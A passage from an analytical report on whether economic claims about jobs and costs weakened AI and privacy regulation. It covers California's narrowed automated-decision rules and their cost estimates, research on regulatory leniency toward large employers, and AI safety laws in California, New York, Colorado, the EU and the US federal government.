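Other accounts gave a different saving. National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) put it at about $2.25 billion, or 64%. Both are correct, because the fall to $143 million concerns only the automated-decision rules, while the 64% covers the whole package:

| Estimated cost | Original rules | Narrowed rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
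| Automated decisions, first year | $835 million | $143 million | −83% |
| Everything else, first year | About $2.7 billion | About $1.1 billion | About −58% |
| Whole package, first year | $3.5 billion | About $1.25 billion | −64% |
| Whole package, ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion | −50% |

The automated-decision rules account for only about $690 million of the $2.25 billion saved in the first year, and cybersecurity audits account for most of the rest. At the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Meeting* (2025), a member of staff gave three reasons why the audits would cost less. Simpler paperwork would cut the hours needed for an audit by about 25%. Businesses would start their audits over three years, which moved part of the first-year cost to later years. And staff now assumed that every business already followed a recognised security framework, because existing law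 required reasonable security.

That last change did not save businesses any money. A company that had been neglecting its security would have to do the same work as before, but the agency would now attribute more of the cost to the older law. The assumption is legally defensible, but it probably makes the new rules look cheaper than such a company would find them.

The $143 million also depends on an assumption about how many businesses the rules would cover. The original estimate for automated decisions ranged from $358 million, if the rules applied to 25% of the 52,326 businesses, to about $1.43 billion, if they applied to all of them. The average of the 25%, 50% and 100% scenarios is $835 million. Staff later expected the rules to cover at most 10%, or 5,233 businesses, which reduces the $1.43 billion to $143 million.

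The cost per business, about $27,000 in the first year, had therefore not changed. The whole 83% fall came from lowering the assumed share of businesses covered from an average of 58% to 10%. If the true share were 20%, the total cost would double to $286 million. Staff told the board they had had little time for the analysis. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* attributes the 10% to the agency's "knowledge and expertise" rather than to a survey.

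Narrower coverage also reduces the public's protection from unfair automated decisions. Critics told CalMatters that an employer could avoid the rules by claiming that its software only advises a human manager. The agency assigned no value to the public's protection in its estimates, so removing most of it appeared only as a saving.

California's figures provide a rough check on the Common Sense Institute's assumption that Colorado's original law would raise companies' costs by 1%. The California agency expected its narrowed automated-decision rules to cost $448 million over ten years, or about $8,600 a year for each business covered. That is 0.03% of costs for a company that spends $28 million a year, roughly the revenue at which California's privacy law applies automatically. Under the Institute's assumption, the same company would have paid $280,000 a year, more than 30 times as much.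 The comparison isn't exact, because Colorado's law was broader and the agency probably left out some costs.

### Benefits that grew as the rules shrank

The board adopted the narrowed rules in July 2025 without further changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official form that accompanied the rules, lists 92,000 jobs eliminated in 2028 and 358,000 created in 2037.

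Each figure is the predicted difference in employment in a single year with and without the rules. The two figures are for different years, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful net figure. Neither isolates the effect of the automated-decision rules, which account for only 9% of the ten-year cost. All the benefits used to predict the 358,000 jobs come from preventing cybercrime through audits and risk assessments.

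The agency estimated those benefits at $282 billion over ten years, up from $186 billion before it narrowed the rules. It explained that reductions in cybercrime would accumulate once the rules were fully in force. But they would also have accumulated under the original rules, which required more of businesses.

A mistake in the forecast of cybercrime probably explains most of the increase. Genest and Williams had pointed out that the agency calculated past growth as a simple average and then compounded it. Suppose losses rise from $100 to $800 over seven years. They have grown by 700%, which is a simple average of 100% a year. But losses that grew by 100% every year would reach $12,800 after seven years. The correct compound rate is about 35%.

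For corporate data breaches, the agency used a growth rate of 66% a year where the correct figure was 30%. It therefore predicted that Californian businesses would lose $105.2 billion to reported cybercrime in 2036, while the corrected rates gave $9.2 billion. The agency assumed that victims report only 20% of losses, which multiplied the total by five, and that the rules would prevent 12.6% of them:

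$105.2 billion × 5 × 0.126 ≈ $66.3 billion

Genest and Williams put the corrected estimate of the benefit in 2036 at $6.7 billion, though their own rounded numbers give about $5.8 billion.

The agency seems to have kept the error in its final estimate and extended it by a year, since the estimate covered 2028–2037 instead of 2027–2036. In the final estimate, the benefit for 2037 is $111 billion. That is 67% more than the old figure of $66.3 billion for 2036, and almost exactly what one more year of growth at the mistaken rate would produce. Replacing the 2027 benefit with the 2037 one in the old total of $186 billion gives about $296 billion. The slower introduction of audits could easily account for the difference between that and the final total of $282 billion.

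The other assumptions were weak too. The 20% figure came from research on how many ransomware attacks victims report, but ransomware caused only 1% of the losses in the agency's data. The 12.6% came from an IBM report on factors that make data breaches more expensive, such as a shortage of skilled staff, which the rules didn't directly address. Genest and Williams also noted that total losses of $523 billion a year would roughly equal the current output of California's business and professional services sector. Companies facing such losses would surely improve their security even if no rule required it.

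The predicted job losses are also hard to explain. The first-year cost had fallen by 64%, but the predicted first-year job loss fell only from 98,000 to 92,000. A proportional drop would have brought it to about 35,000. The final form also lists a less strict alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, more than the $4.8 billion cost of the rules. Presumably the agency had updated its estimate for the rules but not for the alternative.

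These errors don't show that the rules do more harm than good. Preventing even a small amount of cybercrime could be worth $4.8 billion over ten years, and the agency did not try to measure the value of privacy and fair treatment. But the prediction of 358,000 extra jobs is no more reliable than the Chamber's prediction of tens of billions of dollars in losses.

### Did the figures cause the retreat?

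Privacy World's *Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2024) reports that the board saw the $3.5 billion figure on 8 November 2024. The consultants had finished their review for the Chamber a week earlier. The economic estimates did not stop the agency at first, and it began formal rulemaking that month.

Pressure grew in the new year, and much of it concerned legal authority. CalChamber's formal comment, *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), objected first that the agency lacked authority to regulate AI and last that the costs had been underestimated. CalChamber asked the agency to remove all references to AI, drop the provisions on behavioural advertising, and limit the automated-decision rules to significant decisions made without human involvement. The board made most of these changes in May.

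Eighteen legislators sent a critical letter the day after the Chamber's comment. The letter, the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), pointed out that lawmakers had already considered many AI bills in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reported that the Chamber had drafted the letter, which the lead signatory confirmed. The Chamber's drafting was a use of instrumental power, and it makes the letter weaker evidence of independent concern, although the legislators presumably agreed with what they signed.

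Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board in late April, warning that the rules could "impose substantial costs" and urging the agency not to venture "into areas beyond its mandate", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*. The board had already told staff on 4 April to narrow the rules, and Newsom wrote that he was pleased about it, so his letter can't have caused that decision. His office may have influenced it earlier, though, because he also wrote that his office had been raising these concerns with staff for a year.

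The agency had also lost two of its leaders in the months before the vote: Vinhcent Le, the board member who led the drafting, and Ashkan Soltani, the executive director. CalMatters said both were seen as being on the side of consumers. Among the remaining members, Alastair Mactaggart worried that companies would sue and bury the agency's small staff in paperwork. Another member, Worthe, said at the May meeting that the agency should start with something that wouldn't overwhelm businesses or itself, and could add to it later.

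Cost was one of the board's concerns. Staff said in May that the changes followed its wish to "simplify and reduce costs where possible". If cost had been the only concern, the cybersecurity audits would have been the obvious target, since they were more than twice as expensive as the automated-decision rules. But the board mostly delayed and simplified the audits, and drastically cut the scope of the automated-decision rules. That fits the objection about authority better, because the statute explicitly requires annual audits, while the agency's power over AI was in dispute. It could also mean that companies fought harder against the automated-decision rules.

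*Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, blames tech industry lobbying for the retreat. The timing and the close match between the Chamber's requests and the board's changes support that view. But they don't show how much of the lobbying's effect came from economic figures, and nothing in the May discussion suggests that the board relied on the claim of tens of billions in losses.

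The smaller estimate did not satisfy the rules' opponents either. On the day the board adopted the rules, CalChamber (2025) called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin" and complained that the agency had admitted tens of thousands of Californians would be out of work before the end of the decade.

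## Evidence that officials treat economically important firms more gently

California's privacy agency heard about costs, lawsuits and the limits of its authority at the same time, so it is hard to tell which changed its rules. Researchers have the same difficulty when they study how governments treat large employers and banks. Most of the good evidence comes from outside AI, in areas where regulators have kept decades of records on inspections, fines and prosecutions.

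Economic importance can lead to gentler treatment in several ways. Officials may fear losing jobs or investment, which is structural power. They may accept what a firm tells them because they can't check it. Or the firm may spend money on lobbying, donations and hiring former officials. A large employer often has all of these advantages, so evidence that regulators go easy on large employers doesn't reveal why they do it. More specific patterns can help:

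| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Officials fear losses | Leniency rises with a firm's share of local jobs, especially where unemployment is high or an election is close, even if the firm gives no money |
| Officials can't check a firm's information | Leniency follows what the firm told them, and shrinks once they have their own data and analysts |
| The firm spends money on politics | Leniency follows donations and connections, however few people the firm employs, and fades when its allies lose office |

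A study also has to rule out the possibility that the favoured firms behaved better. Leniency can be the right choice, too. An inspector who gives a struggling factory another year to cut its pollution may do the town more good than one who drives it out of business.

### Steel plants and pollution

Deily and Gray (1991), in *Enforcement of pollution regulations in a declining industry*, studied how the Environmental Protection Agency and state agencies treated American steel plants. Regulators took fewer enforcement actions against plants that were likely to close and plants that were major local employers.

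Deily and Gray's 1989 working paper, which uses a slightly different model, gives the size of these effects. It covers 49 plants from 1977 to 1986, when steelmakers faced stricter air-quality standards while demand for their steel was falling. By the end of 1987, 21 of the plants had closed or lost most of their capacity. Deily and Gray estimated each plant's chance of closing from things like its location, size and the age of its equipment. They then compared the number of enforcement actions each year, allowing for how active regulators were in each state:

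| Difference between plants | Difference in enforcement actions |
|---|---|
| Chance of closing 10 percentage points higher | 5% fewer |
| Employment relative to the local workforce 10% higher | 2.2% fewer |
| Emissions 10% higher | 2.1% more |

A plant with 11% of local jobs instead of 10% could therefore emit about 10% more pollution and still expect the same number of enforcement actions. If the relationship holds for larger differences, a plant with twice the share of local jobs would face about 14% fewer actions.

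The employment result suggests that officials fear job losses, because a plant's share of local jobs depends on the size of the town as well as the size of the company. Two plants with 2,000 workers each might belong to the same company and have the same lobbyists, but one could employ much of a small town while the other employed a tiny share of Chicago's workers. Still, Deily and Gray didn't measure lobbying or donations, and a town's main employer may have closer ties to local politicians.

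Another possible explanation for the result on plants at risk of closing is that regulators saw little point in making a company spend millions on equipment for a plant that would soon shut.

Deily and Gray expected regulators to be gentler in counties with high unemployment, where laid-off workers would struggle to find new jobs. Plants there faced more enforcement on average, perhaps because those counties were more polluted. Within those counties, though, regulators were much gentler on the plants most likely to close. A higher risk of closing reduced enforcement only where unemployment exceeded 7.2%, which is consistent with officials worrying about jobs.

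That worry had some basis, since a 10% rise in the paper's index of expected enforcement raised a plant's chance of closing by 4.3 percentage points. Regulators who held back may have saved some jobs while allowing more air pollution.

More recent evidence on pollution is harder to interpret. Washington State University's *EPA criminal sanctions align with area's wealth, not pollution* (2026) describes a study of the agency's criminal cases under Presidents Obama and Trump. A county at the 84th percentile of socioeconomic measures had 24% more enforcement actions than a county in the middle, and enforcement did not correlate with air or water quality. Officials might be sparing employers in poorer places, but the researchers suggest that regulators increasingly pursue individuals and small companies, a trend that fear of mass layoffs would do little to explain.

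### Accounting fraud and large employers

*Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2014) does more to separate the influence of jobs from that of money. It examines which American public companies the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) punished for misstating their accounts between 1982 and 2012. The data cover 11,400 companies and 93,207 company-years, including 694 in which a company misstated its accounts and the SEC later took action.

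Large employers were less likely to face SEC action than other companies with similar assets, accounting quality and political contributions. Their accounts were worse by several measures, so better behaviour doesn't seem to explain this. Heese also looked separately at companies that shareholders had sued, because the lawyers in those cases have no reason to protect jobs. The SEC was less likely to act against the large employers in this group too.

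Other tests examined whether voters mattered. In presidential election years, the SEC was especially gentle with large employers based in closely contested states with many electoral votes. It was also gentler with companies that employed a large share of a congressional district's workers if unemployment there was high and the local representative sat on a committee overseeing the SEC. Only a company's American employees made a difference. Donations might also matter more in an election year, but they wouldn't explain why foreign employees had no effect.

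The SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops, so Heese couldn't tell exactly at what stage of enforcement the leniency began. It may begin early, because large employers received fewer of the letters in which SEC staff question a company's filings.

The blog post *The politics of SEC enforcement or is it data mining?* described the econometrics in an earlier draft of Heese's paper as convincing but its definition of labour intensity as a very big problem. The 2014 paper instead uses the number of employees and controls for company size. The published version, *The Political Influence of Voters' Interests on SEC Enforcement* (Heese 2019), again finds that large employers are less likely to face SEC action.

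Elections don't always help domestic companies. In *The Political Economy of Antibribery Enforcement*, Cohen and Li studied cases under the American law against bribing foreign officials. In the run-up to a Senate election, the probability of a case against foreign firms in the senator's state rose by 23%, while the probability for comparable American firms didn't change. This suggests that politicians may prefer punishing foreign firms to sparing all domestic ones. The result is compatible with Heese's, which showed leniency towards large employers in particular.

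### Political connections

A firm that donates to a politician usually differs from one that doesn't, so comparing the two is weak evidence of what the donation achieved. Close elections allow a better comparison because luck largely decides who wins. If two similar companies each back a candidate, and one candidate wins by 500 votes while the other loses by 500, it is largely chance which company ends up with an ally in Congress.

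*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2023) used close federal elections to study how political connections affect enforcement of the Clean Air Act. The EPA investigated politically connected firms about as often as other firms, but it penalised them less often and fined them less. This leniency was greater for firms with powerful allies.

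This is the clearest evidence that political connections alone can soften enforcement. A company doesn't become a more important employer when its candidate narrowly wins, so the difference in enforcement must come from the connection. Jobs may still matter, since a politician may help a company partly because it employs many voters.

Connections don't always reduce scrutiny, however. Audit Analytics' *Is the SEC Captured?* describes research by Heese, Khan and Ramanna, who found that connected companies get more letters questioning their filings, contrary to popular assumption, and that their reviews are more thorough. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry simply controls the SEC, but the agency might still hesitate to punish the companies it examines closely.

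### Do penalties cost jobs?

Officials who spare an employer to prevent job losses may be guarding against losses that a penalty would not have caused. The economist Taylor Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, studied workplaces that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had inspected without warning. Watson matched those that were fined with very similar ones that weren't, and tracked their employment in census data.

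| Fine per worker | Effect on employment | Effect on the chance of closing |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | About 5% higher | About half as likely |
| Over $100 | About 1% lower | About 70% more likely |

Closures were rare, so the large relative changes in the last column are small in absolute terms. The risk for workplaces with low fines halved, but this was a drop of only about half a percentage point, which implies a starting risk of around 1%. A 70% increase from there would bring it to about 1.7%.

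According to Watson, a fine could increase employment because managers sometimes overlook safety improvements that would pay for themselves, and an inspector makes them go ahead. Protecting builders from lead often only requires washing contaminated clothes, and it saves the employer money on sick workers. Protecting them from methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, requires expensive air filters and monitoring. The average fine was $12 per worker for lead violations and $6,500 for methylene chloride.

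The matching may have missed differences such as bad management, which could make a workplace more likely both to get a large fine and to close. If the results are right, though, officials have reason to worry about expensive safety measures but not about enforcement in general.

### "Too big to jail"

In December 2012 the bank HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle American charges over money laundering and sanctions violations. Its weak controls had allowed drug traffickers to launder at least $881 million. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors filed criminal charges but agreed to drop them after five years if the bank kept its promises to reform.

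Three months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate Judiciary Committee that some financial institutions had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". He explained that criminal charges might harm the national or even the world economy. In May 2013 he told the House Judiciary Committee that banks were not too big to jail.

*Too Big to Jail*, a 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that the Justice Department's own money-laundering specialists had recommended prosecuting HSBC, but that senior officials decided against it because they feared the consequences for the financial system. British authorities had also warned the Americans about this danger. The report accused Holder of misleading Congress about the reasons for the decision.

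The inquiry was partly political, since Republicans were investigating a Democratic administration. It also relied heavily on Treasury records because the Justice Department hadn't handed over all the documents the committee wanted. But Holder's first statement had already described the same fear, and officials seldom admit so openly that a company's importance affects how they apply the law.

The case is strong evidence that officials feared losses, but it doesn't exclude the other explanations. American prosecutors would have found it hard to check how a conviction would affect banks in Europe and Asia, so they may have relied on the warnings they received. The loss they feared was also a financial panic, and a company could employ far more people than HSBC without posing that danger.

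Officials' caution had a precedent in the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after prosecutors charged it in 2002, and its employees lost their jobs. Heese notes that Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, cited Andersen's collapse to argue against charging whole companies. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, said that prosecutors should "of course" consider the consequences of an indictment. This is reasonable, but it gives the largest companies protection that a small company guilty of the same offence wouldn't get.

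Later cases suggest that prosecutors can sometimes convict a large bank without putting it out of business. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2014 and stayed in business, partly because regulators let them keep their licences. In the 2012 HSBC case, the government could also have charged individual bankers, which would have posed much less risk to the financial system, but it didn't prosecute any.

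### Comments on proposed rules

Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite written comments and consider them. Researchers can compare commenters' requests with the final rule, which makes comments useful for studying influence through information.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. It recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as they made up a larger share of the commenters.

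*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias. It also describes a study by Love of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps so that the rule would survive a challenge in court.

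When a rule changes as businesses asked, the reason can be unclear. The businesses may have reported a real cost that the agency had missed, or the agency may have been planning the change anyway. Yackee and Yackee's results therefore show that business comments predict changes to rules, but not whether officials were afraid, misinformed or better informed.

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence in comments on AI. They collected 40 federal dockets, which are records on a possible rule or a request for information, from ten agencies. After removing short comments, mass campaigns and files they couldn't read automatically, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and then compared commenters, adjusting for comment length.

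A business comment of typical length had about four citations. For other groups, the estimates imply these numbers:

| Commenter | Citations compared with business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | About 10 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | About 9 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | About 9 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | About 7 |
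| Individual | 0.62 times | About 2 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, citing research articles 83% less often and legal sources 94% less often. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than businesses did, so businesses may leave the formal case to their associations.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that businesses overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments. That seems right, but officials may still rely on information they can't check. If a company claims without citing anything that a testing rule would delay its next model by a year, the claim is harder to check than one backed by a study. The company may be the only source, and officials may believe it for that reason.

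The method could also miss economic impact studies, because Tran and colleagues removed reports that commenters had attached as supplements. For example, they wouldn't have counted the sources in a jobs study that a trade association attached. They also didn't separate claims about jobs or growth from claims about safety, law or engineering, and they didn't test whether the comments changed any rules.

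### Research on influence over AI policy

The studies that deal most directly with AI companies' influence on policy cover many tactics at once. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines regulatory capture, which it defines as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. The paper draws on 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

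Experts identified agenda-setting as an important form of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews. They mentioned direct advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13 interviews and donations or gifts in only four. One expert reported that AI companies say their economic or political role is too important for governments to interfere with. Another said that companies defend open-source models by arguing that they drive economic growth.

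Besides these economic claims, Wei and colleagues' agenda-setting category included warnings about an arms race with China, attempts to steer discussion towards particular risks, and voluntary standards that companies hoped governments would copy. The figure of 15 therefore doesn't show how many experts thought economic claims were influential, or that the influence succeeded. Most of the experts didn't think that American AI policy had been captured.

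Interviews can reveal private conversations that leave no public record, but these ones took place before much of the data-centre boom.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news coverage. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture and searched for them in 100 articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 instances. They also recorded the arguments that the articles reported:

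| Argument | Share of the 100 articles |
|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% |
| Regulation is red tape | 15% |
| Regulation harms competitiveness or productivity | 12% |

The competitiveness argument is the closest to a claim of economic importance. Eight articles included both this argument and a government repeating the industry's position. This is consistent with officials adopting companies' economic arguments, but a minister who wants growth might make the same argument without hearing it from a company.

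The totals depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the shared collection and in only 3% of those from Reuters. Applying the categories also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They later discussed their differences and settled on a final list.

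Many of the 249 instances also have little to do with persuading officials. For example, breaking an existing privacy or copyright law counts as a mechanism of capture. Birhane and colleagues state that their results don't establish any effect on regulation, so the instances are better read as a list of tactics than as a measure of power.

Both studies focus on what companies do, which makes structural power easy to miss. Birhane and colleagues include a category for economic coercion of governments but limit it to explicit threats. Neither study separates the effect of economic claims from the effects of lobbying, technical expertise or officials' own beliefs.

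Companies' influence can also lead to more regulation. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that officials who write rules specifically for AI will depend on large companies' expertise, and that those companies will shape the rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. He prefers general laws, such as those against fraud and negligence. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors.

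Wei and colleagues mention in a footnote that companies can influence legislators by investing in their districts, but the interviews didn't cover this. A better test of economic importance might compare legislators whose districts gained a data centre with those whose districts lost one to a cancellation, much as Brookings did to measure jobs. If both groups received similar donations and heard from the same lobbyists, but legislators with a new data centre became more likely to vote against AI safety requirements, the investment would be the most likely reason.

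## AI safety laws weighed against economic claims

Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence comes from individual decisions, because officials who veto, sign or delay an AI law usually give a reason. The economic argument probably mattered if a governor cites lost jobs or investment, though the evidence is weaker if only the bill's opponents mentioned jobs. Either way, the governor may have had another sufficient reason, such as a lawsuit, a badly drafted bill or competition with China.

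Officials also often mention "innovation", which is harder to classify. The word can refer to new companies and jobs or just to better technology, so it is weaker evidence than explicit mentions of jobs, growth or investment.

### California's veto and its second attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the largest AI models from causing catastrophes. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers would also have needed the ability to turn those models off. According to the newsletter thezvi, the required safeguards mostly amounted to having, disclosing and following a safety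 policy.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, warning that it would threaten the AI industry's growth and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he then wrote that he took seriously the responsibility to regulate the industry, and he didn't mention jobs, tax revenue or companies leaving.

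His objections were mostly technical. He thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system handled sensitive data or critical decisions. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he thought the rules could burden the state's leading AI companies, but in writing he went only as far as saying that the bill might curtail innovation.

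The technical objections are hard to reconcile with what Newsom did a year later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computing, and which puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the focus on large models had been the decisive problem, he should have vetoed this bill too. The two bills differed much more in what they required:

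| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Be able to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Hold back models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Penalties | Attorney general could sue over harm or imminent threats | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's duties |

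Newsom may have preferred SB 53 because it required less of companies, and one of them, Anthropic, endorsed it. He may also have felt better informed. His veto message had called for rules based on evidence, and in June 2025 a group of experts he had convened published a report that favoured disclosure and incident reporting. But the experts also saw value in outside assessments, which SB 53 doesn't require, so their advice can't fully explain the difference between the bills.

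The AI industry's size is an even weaker explanation for Newsom's decisions. He vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025, when AI companies were more important to California. SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### New York borrows California's wording

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required the largest developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. It also banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths.

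Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of its text with California's wording. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, who still have to report incidents within 72 hours. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

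Opponents had argued that the bill would hurt American companies competing with foreign rivals, but Hochul's official reason for the changes was to create a common standard with California. That is sensible, because a company can then write one safety plan for both states. It doesn't explain why the fines had to fall so far. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, even the original $10 million fine is less than 2% of that revenue, so it was hardly a threat to investment. The ban could have cost a company much more by delaying an important product.

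Lobbying is another possible explanation. A month before Hochul signed, a political fund backed by Andreessen's venture capital firm named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in the coming congressional elections. No public evidence shows that this influenced the governor, but it warned other legislators that they could be targeted for sponsoring such a bill.

### Colorado's delays and replacement

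Colorado's SB 24-205 faced public doubts about its economic effects before anyone had estimated how many jobs it would eliminate. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, was among those urging Governor Jared Polis to reject it in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis signed it, but told legislators in a letter that he was worried about its effect on "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements", The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. He hoped they would amend it before it took effect.

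Colorado first postponed its AI Act from February to June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In May 2026, Governor Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces the act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and notices to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

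The new law still requires businesses to tell people when automated technology will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain it. That person can ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human review the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Suppose an employer's software unfairly rejects older applicants. Colorado's 2024 law would have required the employer to check for that problem before anyone complained. The new law removes that duty. A rejected applicant learns that software was involved and can ask for a review, but may never find out that it rejected other older people too. Colorado's ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

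Polis gave a partly economic reason for signing, saying that replacing the 2024 law "will boost Colorado innovation and entrepreneurship", according to 710 KNUS's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*. *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, reports that many people in the technology industry had warned that the 2024 law would make companies avoid doing business in the state. When Polis said the same day that he was excited to "lower the cost of doing business in Colorado", he was talking about a different law, on how often state agencies review their rules, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

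By then, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block Colorado's 2024 law, the US Justice Department had brought its own challenge, and the state's attorney general had agreed not to enforce the law until a court ruled on xAI's request. President Trump had also singled out the law in an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states.

The timing suggests that this pressure mattered. Opponents had made the economic argument since 2024, but EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that attempts to amend the law in the 2025 session failed. The lawsuits and the executive order came after those attempts and before the 2026 amendment passed. But legislators had also had another year to negotiate, and the law was only weeks from taking effect. Even its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, now called it "pretty aggressive".

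Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) gives another explanation, which is that worries about overregulation elsewhere, including a European agreement of May 2026, led Colorado to set up the committee that recommended the changes. The European agreement can't have been a cause, because the committee had finished its work before Polis signed the new law in mid-May.

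### The European postponement

The European Union's AI Act was due to impose its main duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, the duties could start as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety laws. In May 2026, EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, according to Goodwin.

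The Commission's economic reason for the delay was to reduce the burden on European businesses. It also pointed out that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The missing standards alone might have justified a delay, since without them each company would have to work out for itself what counts as compliance, at greater expense and with less certainty.

A delay is much milder than a repeal, because the duties stay in the law. But it gives opponents more time to weaken them. It also prolongs the time when businesses know a rule is coming but not exactly what it will require. Przeworski and Wallerstein's model suggests that such waiting can itself discourage investment.

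### Washington against the states

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again to override them in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives economic reasons. It credits the administration's deregulation with "trillions of dollars of investments" and says that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. It also says that Colorado's law might force AI models to produce false results, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that the country is in a race with its adversaries. Trump might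 have issued the order for any of these other reasons alone.

The concern about start-ups fits some laws better than others. Colorado's 2024 law covered many ordinary businesses that used AI, while the main duties in SB 53 apply only to very large developers. The number of laws also matters less than how much they differ. Suppose a safety plan costs $2 million to write, and adapting it for another state costs $50,000 if the laws are nearly identical or $1 million if they conflict. Complying in ten states would cost $2.45 million in the first case and $11 million in the second. Sacks warned at the World Economic Forum in January that America could lose the AI race if states had "1,200 different AI laws" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). New York copied California's wording, which shows how states can reduce the differences between their laws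 without federal help.

Trump's order told his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, but it exempted several subjects, including most state laws on data-centre infrastructure. If the main aim had been to protect jobs and investment, a moratorium on data centres would have been the obvious law to override, since it stops construction directly. The exemption may make good political sense, because many voters want a say over what developers build near them. But the order leaves alone the state laws most likely to reduce investment and targets others whose effect is much less certain.

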